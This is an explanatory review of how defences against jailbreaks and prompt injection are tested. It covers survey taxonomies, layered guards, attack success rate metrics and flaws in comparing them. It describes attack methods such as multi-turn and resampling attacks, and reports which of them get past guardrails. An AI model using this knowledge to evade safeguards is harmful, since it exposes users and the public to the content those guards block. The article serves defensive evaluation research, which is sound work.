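# Testing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection: surveys, benchmarks and layered safeguards

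## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and layered defences

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to write more text. Developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building weapons. Companies then use the model to build chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which use tools to do things like read mail, browse the web or run code. Attacks on both kinds of system fall roughly into two families.

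A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid. The attacker is the user, who is working against the developer who set the rules, and the people at risk are mostly outside the conversation. In a harmless case, a shop sets up its chatbot never to swear, and a customer gets it to swear and posts the screenshot.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. The attacker is an outsider, and the user is usually the victim. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term in 2022, calls the risk "frustratingly difficult" to explain to developers. An accident that Willison described in June 2024 illustrates it well. Somebody had built a chatbot to answer questions about Willison's software. It searched the software's documentation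 for passages close to the question and pasted them into the model's input. When the builder asked about the meaning of life, the closest passage was a release note containing a sample command that told a model to play a gerbil, so the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil.

No one had planted that command, and it caused no harm. But if an attacker writes the text and the model has access to a mailbox, the same mechanism can leak private emails. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that an attacker has slipped into ordinary input.

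### Disputed terms

Many sources, but not all, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who the attacker and victim are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe jailbreaks as attacks by the user on the model's designer, and injections as attacks by a bad actor on the user. They add that jailbreaks are usually meant to produce content that harms the public, while injections are meant to harm particular people by stealing their data or deleting their files. NIST likewise attributes planted instructions to a third party and notes that the main user is often the one harmed.

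*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), a study of combined defences, instead treats jailbreaking as a prevalent form of prompt injection. It takes this usage from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks in software. OWASP's list of August 2026 put prompt injection first for the third year in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. If OWASP has kept its earlier usage, that ranking covers jailbreaks as well as attacks such as emails containing malicious instructions.

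Willison insists on distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking, though on different grounds from Nasr and colleagues. In a March 2024 post, Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application combines trusted instructions from its developer with untrusted text from someone else. By this rule, a user who makes a translation app talk like a pirate has carried out a prompt injection, even though no third party was involved and no user was harmed. Willison defines jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety filters.

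Li and Fung take a third position in their survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, which criticises earlier surveys for listing jailbreaks and prompt injection side by side. They argue that prompt injection is a technique, while a jailbreak is an objective. An attacker can inject instructions to jailbreak a model or to make it reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Their logic is hard to fault, and NIST gives an example of the overlap, in which text planted in a document carries a jailbreak. For testing, though, dividing the two by attacker is more practical, because it determines whether the tester counts forbidden answers, as for jailbreaks, or mostly actions the user never asked for, as for prompt injection.

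### Six places for a defence

Luo and Han sort defences into six stages, from building the model to checking its answer. Suppose a user wants a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, and disguises the request as something innocent.

The earliest defence is applied during training, when developers remove harmful material from the data and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They can only use examples they thought of in advance, so this defence depends heavily on how well the model generalises to new requests. Safety training usually covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can understand, and NIST describes a class of jailbreaks that exploit this gap. Training also requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a lot of computing power, and removing harmful data may make the model worse at recognising harm.

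An input guard can check the request before the target model processes it. *SoK* (2025), by Xunguang Wang and colleagues, calls this the first line of defence; the title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security. Some input guards detect strings of gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is under a language model. Others are guard models, separate models that classify a text as safe or unsafe. An input guard has only the prompt to go on, so it has to recognise the phishing request despite its disguise. Input guards also use memory, add some delay and sometimes refuse an innocent user. The guards that Luo and Han ran on inputs range from 86 million to 20 billion parameters, and the largest is bigger than some of the models it protected.

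Input modification changes a request before passing it to the target model. The defender may add a reminder to behave responsibly, a few examples of refusals, or a string of text that an optimisation procedure has found to discourage harmful answers. The defender hopes the model will then refuse the phishing email by itself. Most of these methods need no extra model, so they cost little to run, but they also alter every harmless request. NIST warns that paraphrasing the input can be costly or make the answers worse. It also warns that SmoothLLM has to query the model several times per request, because it combines the answers to several randomly altered copies.

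Inference-stage defences work inside the target model while it processes a request. They may inspect the model's internal states or its gradients (measures of how the output would change if the weights changed), or steer the choice of each next word. According to *SoK*, this reveals more than the prompt alone, since a disguised request may still leave traces of its content in the computation. But the defender needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet normally lacks.

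If all of this fails and the model drafts the phishing email, output refinement passes the draft to a second language model, which can inspect, rewrite or reject it. Checking an actual answer involves less guesswork. However, it requires another round of generation and a longer wait, and the second model may spoil a good answer.

The output guard comes last. It reads the request and the answer together, then releases or blocks the answer. It can recognise a phishing email even if the request that produced it seemed innocent. However, the operator has already paid to generate the whole answer, and a guard that must read all of it delays harmless users too. Some guard models can check either requests or answers. Luo and Han limit their experiments to input guards, input modification and output guards, because a developer can add these to somebody else's model without changing its weights.

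In prompt injection, the user's request is innocent and the hostile text arrives later, in a document or a search result, so a guard that checks only what the user typed will miss it. NIST lists ways to adapt defences to this: filtering instructions out of third-party material, marking untrusted text, and training models to trust instructions to different degrees depending on their source.

### Defence in depth

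Since every stage has gaps, developers often use several at once. This approach, called defence in depth, protects a model with several layers so that one may stop an attack that another has missed. The term comes from military planning, and safety engineers, especially designers of nuclear power stations, developed it into a method. In a reactor, ceramic pellets hold the fuel, sealed metal tubes hold the pellets, a steel vessel and its cooling circuit enclose the tubes, and a containment building surrounds them all. The designers allow for the failure of any one barrier by considering what protection would remain.

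The analogy holds only in part for language models, because an attacker, unlike a cracked pipe, searches for the next weak point. Adding layers also reduces risk less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, unless the layers fail independently. NIST presents detection systems as an additional layer of "supplementary assurance", but warns that they may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

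Willison was blunter when OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, promised defence in depth for the company's Atlas browser in October 2025. He worried about "a false sense of security", because if an attack is harder but still possible, somebody will get through. He argues that in application security, stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade. This seems right when one successful attack does all the damage, as when an agent leaks a password. It is less clearly right when the harm grows with the number of successes, as with bulk scam messages, because a layer that stops most attempts is still worth having.

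One response is to add a layer that limits what a deceived model can do, without trying to recognise attacks. NIST suggests designing systems to allow for injections sometimes succeeding, for instance by giving separate models separate permissions. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison recommends with some reservations, is a simple version of this approach. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Willison pointed out that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Meta then relabelled the permitted pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

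### How a test is put together

A test of a defence against jailbreaks needs five parts: a list of harmful goals that the model ought to refuse, an attack that turns each goal into one or more prompts, a target model to attack, the defence itself, and a judge that decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. For most of their work, Luo and Han use a public set of 100 harmful goals called JBB-Behaviors.

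The usual summary is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of goals that the attack achieved. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} I(Q_d),$$

where $D$ is the set of goals, $Q_d$ is the attempt at goal $d$, and $I$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Researchers run the attack once without the defence and once with it, keeping everything else the same, including the query budget (the number of attempts per goal). Without the undefended run a low score means little, since the model may have refused nearly everything anyway.

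The judge is the part of an evaluation most likely to go wrong unnoticed. Early judges looked for keywords and were often wrong. Language models have largely replaced them, but Luo and Han note that these still produce both false positives and false negatives, and that no method clearly agrees best with human judgments. Researchers also dispute what a success rate measures when attacks get several attempts at each goal, and a perfect judge would not settle that dispute.

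A system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so a test must also include harmless requests. Researchers use these to measure utility and the false positive rate. Utility is how well the defended model still does ordinary work. Luo and Han measure it with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the defended model's answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model. The score is the share of comparisons the defended model wins, corrected for length. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. Luo and Han measure it with 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some of the refusals they examined concerned the credit card details of fictional characters.

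A defence can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. It may wrongly refuse a few odd questions but leave the average quality of everyday answers almost unchanged, or it may make every answer slightly vaguer without ever blocking anything.

A small invented example shows how the numbers fit together. An attack tries 100 harmful goals on an undefended model and achieves 20, so the attack success rate is 20/100, or 20%. The researchers add a defence and repeat the attack, and now 5 goals succeed, which makes 5%. The drop is 15 percentage points. The relative reduction compares that drop with the starting point:

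$$\frac{20\% - 5\%}{20\%} = 75\%.$$

They also send 100 harmless requests that the undefended model had answered, and the defence blocks 8 of them, a false positive rate of 8%.

A relative reduction does not measure the remaining risk. A defence that cut the success rate from 80% to 20% would also score 75%, but one attack in five would still work. With only five successes remaining, the judge's errors matter too. If it had wrongly counted two harmless answers as harmful, the true success rate would be 3%.

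Whether an 8% false positive rate is tolerable depends on who uses the system. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks like those in the test. About two attacks would succeed each day without the defence, and about one every two days with it. At a false positive rate of 8%, the defence would also reject about 800 harmless requests a day. The rate for ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because sets like XSTest consist of borderline prompts and most everyday requests are far from borderline. An operator would have to measure that rate separately.

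## What the surveys classify and what they find missing

Testers have to decide which attacks to run against a defence and what to measure. Surveys of the research literature help with both. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is unusually thorough on measurement. It sorts attacks and defences into classes, proposes a set of metrics called Security Cube, and uses them to test 13 attacks and 5 defences.

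### Classes of attack and defence

Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks published from 2023 to 2025. They give each one a single class, according to its dominant mechanism:

- Logprob-based attacks (9 of the 34) use numerical signals from a model, such as word probabilities or gradients, to guide a search for a prompt.
- Strategy-based attacks (8) rely on persuasion or framing that people have devised.
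- LLM-based attacks (6) have another language model write and revise the prompts.
- Multi-round attacks (5) spread the request over several turns of a conversation.
- Flaw-based attacks (3) exploit gaps in a particular model's training, for example in some languages.
- Shuffle-based attacks (2) make small changes to the surface of the text.
- Template-based attacks (1) vary a stock of ready-made prompts.

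Most of these attacks need only black-box access, in which the attacker can send prompts and read the answers. A white-box attacker can also see the model's weights and gradients. The threat model here, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, covers both kinds of access but excludes attackers who can retrain the model.

The 20 defences on the list fall into five classes by where they act. Four pre-filters screen the request, and one system prompt defence adds safety instructions to the developer's standing instructions. Seven fine-tuning defences retrain the model, four intra-process defences monitor or steer it while it writes, and four post-filters block or revise the finished answer. This classification is close to Luo and Han's six stages, but merges output refinement and output guards.

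### Gaps in earlier evaluations

Xu and colleagues also compared 28 earlier surveys, benchmarks and testing frameworks. All 28 used attack success rates. Xu and colleagues report that 20 judged attacks by nothing else, though the marks in their comparison table seem to add up to 18. None checked whether an attack works consistently, and according to the table, only five checked whether a defence harms ordinary work.

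The figure of five may be too low. Xu and colleagues mark the benchmark *PandaGuard* (2025) as ignoring utility, but it describes trade-offs among safety, cost and performance in its conclusion, which draws on 49 models, 19 attacks and 12 defences. Researchers who draw up tables like this tend to make their own work look good, and the only complete row in this one belongs to Xu and colleagues. Still, the missing column for consistency is a real gap, because an attack that works on one try in three poses a different problem from one that works every time on a third of requests.

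### The Security Cube metrics

Security Cube has separate metrics for attacks, defences and judges. The attack metrics are the ordinary success rate, $\alpha$, stability, three measures of how well an attack transfers between models, a measure of its effect inside the model, and its cost.

To measure stability, the tester repeats an attack several times on each of $K$ harmful prompts and works out a success rate for each prompt. Stability is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of those rates:

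$$\beta = \operatorname{std}(\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_K).$$

Lower values mean a steadier attack. But an attack that always works on half of the prompts and never works on the other half scores 0.5, the worst possible value, even though repeating it would give the same results.

The published scores seem to come from a different, more sensible calculation. Xu and colleagues tried each attack ten times on each of 12 questions, and most of their scores for single questions are 0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.46, 0.49 or 0.50. These are the standard deviations of ten yes-or-no results when zero, one, two, three, four or five of them differ from the rest. If so, the score does measure consistency between tries. But ten failures count as perfectly stable, just as ten successes do, so the score means little without the success rate.

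Transfer matters because an attacker may develop prompts on one model and use them on another. If an attack has success rate $\alpha$ on the source model and its prompts then have success rate $\eta$ on the target model, the transfer ratio is

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}.$$

An attack that succeeds 40% of the time on the source and 10% on the target has a ratio of 0.25.

The concentration index, which Xu and colleagues abbreviate to CIPA, shows whether an attack's success comes from a few models or from many. They adapted it from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, with which economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The tester runs the attack on $N$ models, expresses each success rate as a share of the total, and adds up the squared shares:

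$$\text{CIPA} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \cdots + s_N^2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1 + \cdots + \alpha_N}.$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time on each of four models. The rates add up to 120%, so each model's share is one quarter, and

$$\text{CIPA} = 4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.25.$$

If an attack succeeds on only one of the four models, the shares are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the index is 1. The reciprocal is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of models on which the attack succeeds, which is 1 in this case and 1/0.25 = 4 when the attack succeeds equally on all four.

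The lowest possible value is $1/N$, so an index from a study of four models cannot be compared directly with one from a study of ten. The index also does not measure how often an attack succeeds, so an attack that works 1% of the time on every model scores the same as one that works 90% of the time on every model.

The two remaining attack metrics are simpler. Depth of disruption is the distance between the model's average internal state on prompts that succeeded and its average state on prompts that failed. Overhead is how long an attack takes and how many tokens it uses. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

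For defences, Xu and colleagues define the defence success rate as

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha_d$ is the attack success rate with the defence in place. This is the relative reduction under another name. The other two defence metrics are the change in the model's score on ordinary tasks and the extra tokens, time and memory that the defence needs.

They check judges against human labels by measuring the gap between the attack success rate the judge reports and the rate the humans report. This gap can hide mistakes that cancel out, since a judge that wrongly counts ten failures as successes and ten successes as failures has a gap of zero. They also use Fleiss' kappa, which measures how often several raters agree on individual cases beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance-level agreement. They record the tokens each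 judge uses as well. On 300 labelled cases, a judge made of several cooperating model agents came within 0.34 percentage points of the human success rate. LlamaGuard, a guard model that can also serve as a judge, was off by 8.33 points but ran 47 times faster.

### How the extra metrics change the ranking of attacks

For the main benchmark, Xu and colleagues ran the 13 attacks on ten models with the 200 harmful goals of HarmBench, a public test set. Counting the runs with defences, they made more than 48,000 attempts. These are their results for the five attacks with the highest average success rates and for BON, which had the lowest:

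| Attack | Class | Average success | Concentration index | Average success after transfer | Stability score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | strategy | 66.6% | 0.12 | 32.3% | 0.44 | 5,682 |
| ActorBreaker | multi-round | 61.4% | 0.11 | 30.6% | 0.15 | 81,789 |
| LLM-Adaptive | logprob | 57.7% | 0.16 | 43.4% | 0.03 | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker | strategy | 54.6% | 0.11 | 18.0% | 0.06 | 889 |
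| GPTFuzzer | template | 52.2% | 0.14 | 7.8% | 0.24 | 15,959 |
| BON | shuffle | 18.1% | 0.16 | 4.1% | 0.16 | 28,781 |

ReNeLLM has the highest success rate but is the least stable of the 13 attacks. It gave mixed results on all 12 questions in the stability test, so a single run against a new defence could easily be misleading.

LLM-Adaptive ranks only third on success, but it is the steadiest attack and transfers best to other models. Its concentration index of 0.16 is equivalent to success spread evenly over about six models. This matches the detailed results, in which it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four, so no model was close to its 57.7% average. It also used the most tokens, about 500 times as many as CodeAttacker on the one model where Xu and colleagues measured token use.

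CodeAttacker ranks fourth of the 13 attacks by success, but it uses the fewest resources, is the second steadiest, and its success is among the most even across models. A developer who planned defences from success rates alone would probably underrate it.

The transfer ratio is less informative. DrAttack has the highest ratio, 2.62, but its prompts succeeded on only 11.4% of attempts against the target models. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts developed against a well-guarded model may fail on that model and then work on a weaker one. Small denominators probably also raise the ratio. DrAttack's success rate in the main benchmark was 2.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the source models, and dividing by a number that small gives a high ratio even when few prompts transfer.

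### How the five defences compared

Xu and colleagues tested the defences one at a time on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Hidden State Guard, which checks a model's internal states for signs of an attack, did best. For 11 of the 13 attack methods, it reduced successful attacks by at least 96% on both models. The exceptions were Multijail, which uses several languages, and ActorBreaker, which works through conversation. It reduced successful ActorBreaker attacks by 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama. ActorBreaker had succeeded 68% of the time on the undefended Llama model, so a 46% reduction would leave a success rate of about 37%.

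The weaker defences varied much more. LlamaGuard, used here to filter requests, removed all of BON's successes on Llama but none of those from PAIR, an LLM-based attack. Averaged over the 13 attacks, SelfReminder, which adds a safety reminder to the system prompt, removed 91% of successes on Llama but only 31% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues think a reminder can only reinforce safety training that the model already has.

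By contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) found that a reminder cut the attack success rate on a Mistral-7B model from 50% to 10%. This test used only 20 prompts and a rule-based judge with known defects, so it is much weaker evidence than the larger test, which used 13 attacks and 200 goals. The two tests also differed in the wording of the reminders and the mix of attacks. Both found that a defence's effect can depend heavily on the model. In the smaller test, paraphrasing the request cut the success rate from 45% to 5% on a Llama model but gave no useful reduction on Mistral.

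The defences also differed in how many tokens and how much time they added. CircuitBreaker, a fine-tuning defence, added no tokens and about 0.2 seconds. Aligner, which rewrites answers, added nearly 2,300 tokens and 30 seconds, and it also spoiled some correct answers. Xu and colleagues report that the filters and the reminder hardly affected utility, but they measured utility with logic and mathematics problems and questions about American football. Few of those resemble a harmful request, so the test would miss most of the wrongful refusals that a set like XSTest reveals.

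Two of the five defences are pre-filters and none is an intra-process defence, so one of the survey's classes went untested. Xu and colleagues recommend testing detectors of internal states against attackers who know about the detectors. They also recommend trying defences in combination, as Luo and Han have since done.

### Where the classifications agree and conflict

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as *Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security*, is a broader survey of 272 papers up to May 2026. It classifies attacks first by the attacker's access and then by mechanism, and defences first by aim (detecting an attack or reducing its effect) and then by where they act. A third classification covers the model weaknesses that attacks exploit. One of these is a tendency to follow instructions whatever their source, which also underlies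 prompt injection.

They treat the threat model as part of each result. Their testing platform records every experiment as a set of five components,

$$\langle M, A, D, S, J \rangle,$$

which stand for the target model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. The record includes settings such as the attacker's access, the query budget and any second model that helps to write the prompts. Hong and colleagues regard two results as directly comparable only if the components and the relevant settings match.

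The surveys by Xu and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues (*SoK*, on guardrails) all distinguish checks before, during and after the model's work. *SoK* uses this stage as one of six dimensions to describe each guardrail. It covers only safeguards around a model, not its training.

The surveys conflict on individual methods because Xu and colleagues give each method one label, while Hong and colleagues allow several. Xu and colleagues count circuit breaking as fine-tuning, but Hong and colleagues put it among direct changes to a model's internals, which they explicitly separate from ordinary fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues class SmoothLLM, which combines answers to several altered copies of a request, as a post-filter, whereas Hong and colleagues group it with methods that transform the input. Both descriptions fit, since SmoothLLM changes the request and then combines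 the answers.

These choices can change a survey's conclusions. Xu and colleagues name strategy-based attacks as one of the two most effective types. A simple average of their published success rates is 48.8% for the four strategy-based attacks they tested and 45.2% for the two LLM-based ones. They class ReNeLLM as strategy-based, but Hong and colleagues group it with attacks in which a language model helps with the search. Moving ReNeLLM to the LLM-based class changes the averages to 42.9% and 52.3%, which reverses the order. Xu and colleagues name multi-round attacks as the other most effective type, but their benchmark includes only one.

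Hong and colleagues found the same fragility when they tested 20 attacks on 11 models. On the black-box models, attacks that disguise the text of a request appeared to lead by 2.3 percentage points, but they trailed by 1.7 points without one method, CodeChameleon. On the white-box models, attacks made with a model's help appeared to lead by 3.9 points, but they trailed by 2.0 points without GPTFuzzer. Classes like these are useful for checking that a test covers different kinds of attack, but they are a poor guide to which kind is most dangerous.

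*From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by their impact and visibility, and follows them from text models to models that handle images and then to agents. *Jailbreaking LLMs* (Hakim, Gharami and colleagues, 2026) orders attacks from simple prompt manipulation to sophisticated attacks that use several media, and includes jailbreaks that make robots do physical harm. Ordering attacks by sophistication shows how the field developed, but it is awkward for choosing tests, since some of the simplest attacks in Xu and colleagues' benchmark outperformed much more elaborate ones.

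### Scoring security, efficiency and utility together

Wang and colleagues propose three measures for choosing a guardrail, fewer than Security Cube uses. They measure security by the attack success rate with the guardrail in place, utility by the false positive rate, and efficiency by the computing overhead, which affects the operator's costs and the user's wait.

They applied these measures to 13 guardrail settings and found that the ranking depends greatly on whether it includes all three. GuardReasoner, set to check requests before the target model saw them, let the fewest attacks through, with an attack success rate of 13.5%. But it came last on the combined score, while another guardrail, Prompt Guard, came first. However, a combined score can hide as much as a success rate does, because speed can make up for missed attacks. An operator who wants to stop a system from giving instructions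 for building weapons might still choose GuardReasoner despite the delay.

The surveys also use "utility" to mean different things. Wang and colleagues use it for the harmless requests that a defence blocks, and Xu and colleagues use it for accuracy on ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues come closest to measuring both, since they record accuracy, the share of instructions followed and the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

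Their results show that a single measure, such as the refusal rate, can miss much of the harm a defence does to a model's usefulness. Back-translation, a defence that paraphrases requests by reconstructing them, cut the share of instructions that the black-box models followed correctly by 60 percentage points on one test, but refusals rose by only 2.6 points across the two open-ended tests.

### Whether defences lag behind attacks

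Several surveys state that defences lag behind attacks. Xu and colleagues write that they lag "far behind", and Hakim and colleagues describe a "persistent asymmetry" between the two. This could mean that researchers produce fewer defences than attacks, that the defences do not work, or that the ones that work cost too much.

Xu and colleagues support this claim mainly by counting 34 attacks in one table and 20 defences in the other. These counts are weak evidence because the tables include only representative works, and Wang and colleagues list 45 guardrails without counting any defence that acts through training. Even complete counts would not settle the matter, since one good defence could stop thirty attacks. Xu and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that an attacker needs only one way through while a defender has to guard against all of them. That explains why complete security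 is hard, but it does not show how often attacks on a defended system succeed.

In *Jailbreaking LLMs*, Hakim and colleagues instead report success rates of 90–99% for advanced automated attacks on open-weight models and 80–94% for black-box attacks on proprietary ones. They also report that attacks which learn from the model's replies often succeed more than 15% of the time even against layered protections. These ranges pool studies that are hard to compare, but taken at face value they suggest that layers help a good deal, because 15% is far below 80%.

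In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues also object to the high figures, arguing that earlier evaluations tested models alone, whereas companies usually deploy them with content filters. A 90% success rate on a bare model may be a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against the product people use.

Some evidence also suggests that the models themselves have improved. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the average attack success rate was 61.9% on Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, but 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini and 23.2% on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Companies might have achieved this by training on HarmBench itself, so Xu and colleagues trained two older models on it to check. Attacks on those models succeeded 32.1% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the best newer models, which suggests that exposure to the test explains only part of the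 gain. But not all newer models improved. DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, released in 2024 and 2025, were about as vulnerable as Mistral-7B, and ReNeLLM still succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these models are now well behind the current ones, so the figures show that progress was possible but not how well current models resist attacks.

The best argument that defences lag behind attacks is that they make models less useful. In Hong and colleagues' tests on black-box models, an output filter reduced the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 60.6 percentage points. SmoothLLM reduced accuracy by only 2.8 points but left the attack success rate at 22.8%. The output filter was a deliberately simple phrase matcher, so its result exaggerates how much filtering reduces accuracy. PrimeGuard, which routes requests according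 to their risk, did much better on white-box models, where it reduced the attack success rate from 37.9% to 6.9% and accuracy by 4 points. On open-ended tasks, it reduced performance by about 10 to 12 points. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six guardrails on models that control physical agents and reports a similar three-way trade-off between effectiveness, usability and efficiency.

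Defences also appear weak against attacks that unfold over a conversation. Wang and colleagues found that most guardrails failed against attacks that adapt over several turns. Hidden State Guard, the best of the five defences Xu and colleagues tested, stopped fewer than half of the ActorBreaker attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But ActorBreaker was the only multi-turn attack in their tests, and Hong and colleagues' platform cannot yet run any, so the evidence for this weakness is still thin.

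## When two attack success rates can be compared

When researchers say that one defence beats another, or that defences lag behind attacks, they are usually comparing attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are unsound and that larger samples would not fix the problem.

They use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% on the old one. If the researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three, they cannot conclude from these figures that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

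An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack achieves a certain kind of goal under certain conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make two rates comparable. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival probabilities, for example, are not. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its probability.

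To check either condition, a tester has to define the probability by specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals matter and in what proportions, and what the attacker can do. Most studies skip this step and use a judge in place of a definition of success and a list of prompts in place of a population of goals. Either can be a poor substitute.

Using the same procedure can still give an unfair comparison, for instance if a developer has trained only the newer of two models on the test's prompts. A fair comparison can also use different procedures. A test for toxic speech in Canada, for example, would need different material in English and in French.

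### One attempt or the best of many

When the attacker has several attempts at each goal, many researchers count the goal as achieved if any attempt works. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the attack success rate is 1% when one attempt is allowed. When 392 are allowed and any success counts, the rate rises to $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$, although the model is no less safe than before.

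Generation Exploitation is an attack that varies the settings controlling how randomly a model picks its words. The paper that introduced it reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an older attack that searches for a string of text to add to the prompt. But for each goal, the researchers sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings for Generation Exploitation, or 392 answers in total, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. They sampled only one answer per goal for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues say these two figures therefore cannot show which attack is better.

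They also reran the experiment to see how the settings affected the results. On the 13B model, the average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% at almost every setting, while the best-of-49 rate rose steeply as the answers became more random. This is possible because the same average can come from different spreads of success across goals. If 20 goals in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. If every goal succeeds 20% of the time, the single-answer rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. More randomness had moved many goals from practically no chance of success to a small one. The pattern was less clean on the 7B version, where the single-answer rate rose too.

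Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined JailbreakRadar, as it is now known, a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models by Junjie Chu and colleagues. Chu and colleagues had made about 50 attempts per goal with the jailbreak methods, but only one with the plain requests that served as a baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the plain requests 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the goals. The best jailbreak had scored 88%, plus or minus four points, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

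The 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, because Chouldechova and colleagues could not use the same judge, and they set the randomness unusually high. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one in a batch of 50 harmless answers about 39% of the time. Some of the 83% may be errors of this kind, but the results for the jailbreaks that had 50 attempts may include them too.

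In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found that BON, an attack that keeps resampling with small random changes to the text, had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks. After they corrected for false positives, it had the lowest.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt per goal, random changes to letters succeeded less often than ADV-LLM, which uses a model trained to write additions to the prompt. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 they had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

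Since 1,000 attempts per goal are expensive, Feng and colleagues propose estimating the result from a smaller number. They assume that the success probabilities of the different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals that the attacker has still not achieved after $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-a}$, where $a$ is a parameter that they fit to the data. A small $a$ means that many goals have almost no chance of success, so the rate climbs slowly. From a measured rate at $n$ attempts, the estimate for $N$ attempts is

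$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

For example, suppose an attack achieves 40% of the goals within 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4. By the thousandth attempt, the share of goals not yet achieved is multiplied by $(1/10)^{0.4} \approx 0.4$, falling from 60% to about 24%, so the estimated success rate is 76%. Across three attacks, two models and two judges, estimates from 100 attempts missed the measured rate at 1,000 by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method missed by 12 points. It puts each goal's observed success rate into the formula for $K$ attempts, so it treats any goal without a success in the first 100 attempts as impossible. Both methods predict the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

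Researchers also differ in how they combine results from several prompts. Suppose an attacker tries three ready-made prompts on four goals. Prompt A achieves goals 1 and 2, prompt B achieves goal 3, and prompt C achieves goal 1. Four of the 12 attempts succeed, which is 33%. The best single prompt achieves 50% of the goals, and the three prompts together achieve 75%. Papers use both of the higher figures, sometimes under the same name. JailbreakRadar uses "Top-1" to mean success with at least one prompt, while the GPTFuzzer paper uses it to mean the success rate of the best single prompt.

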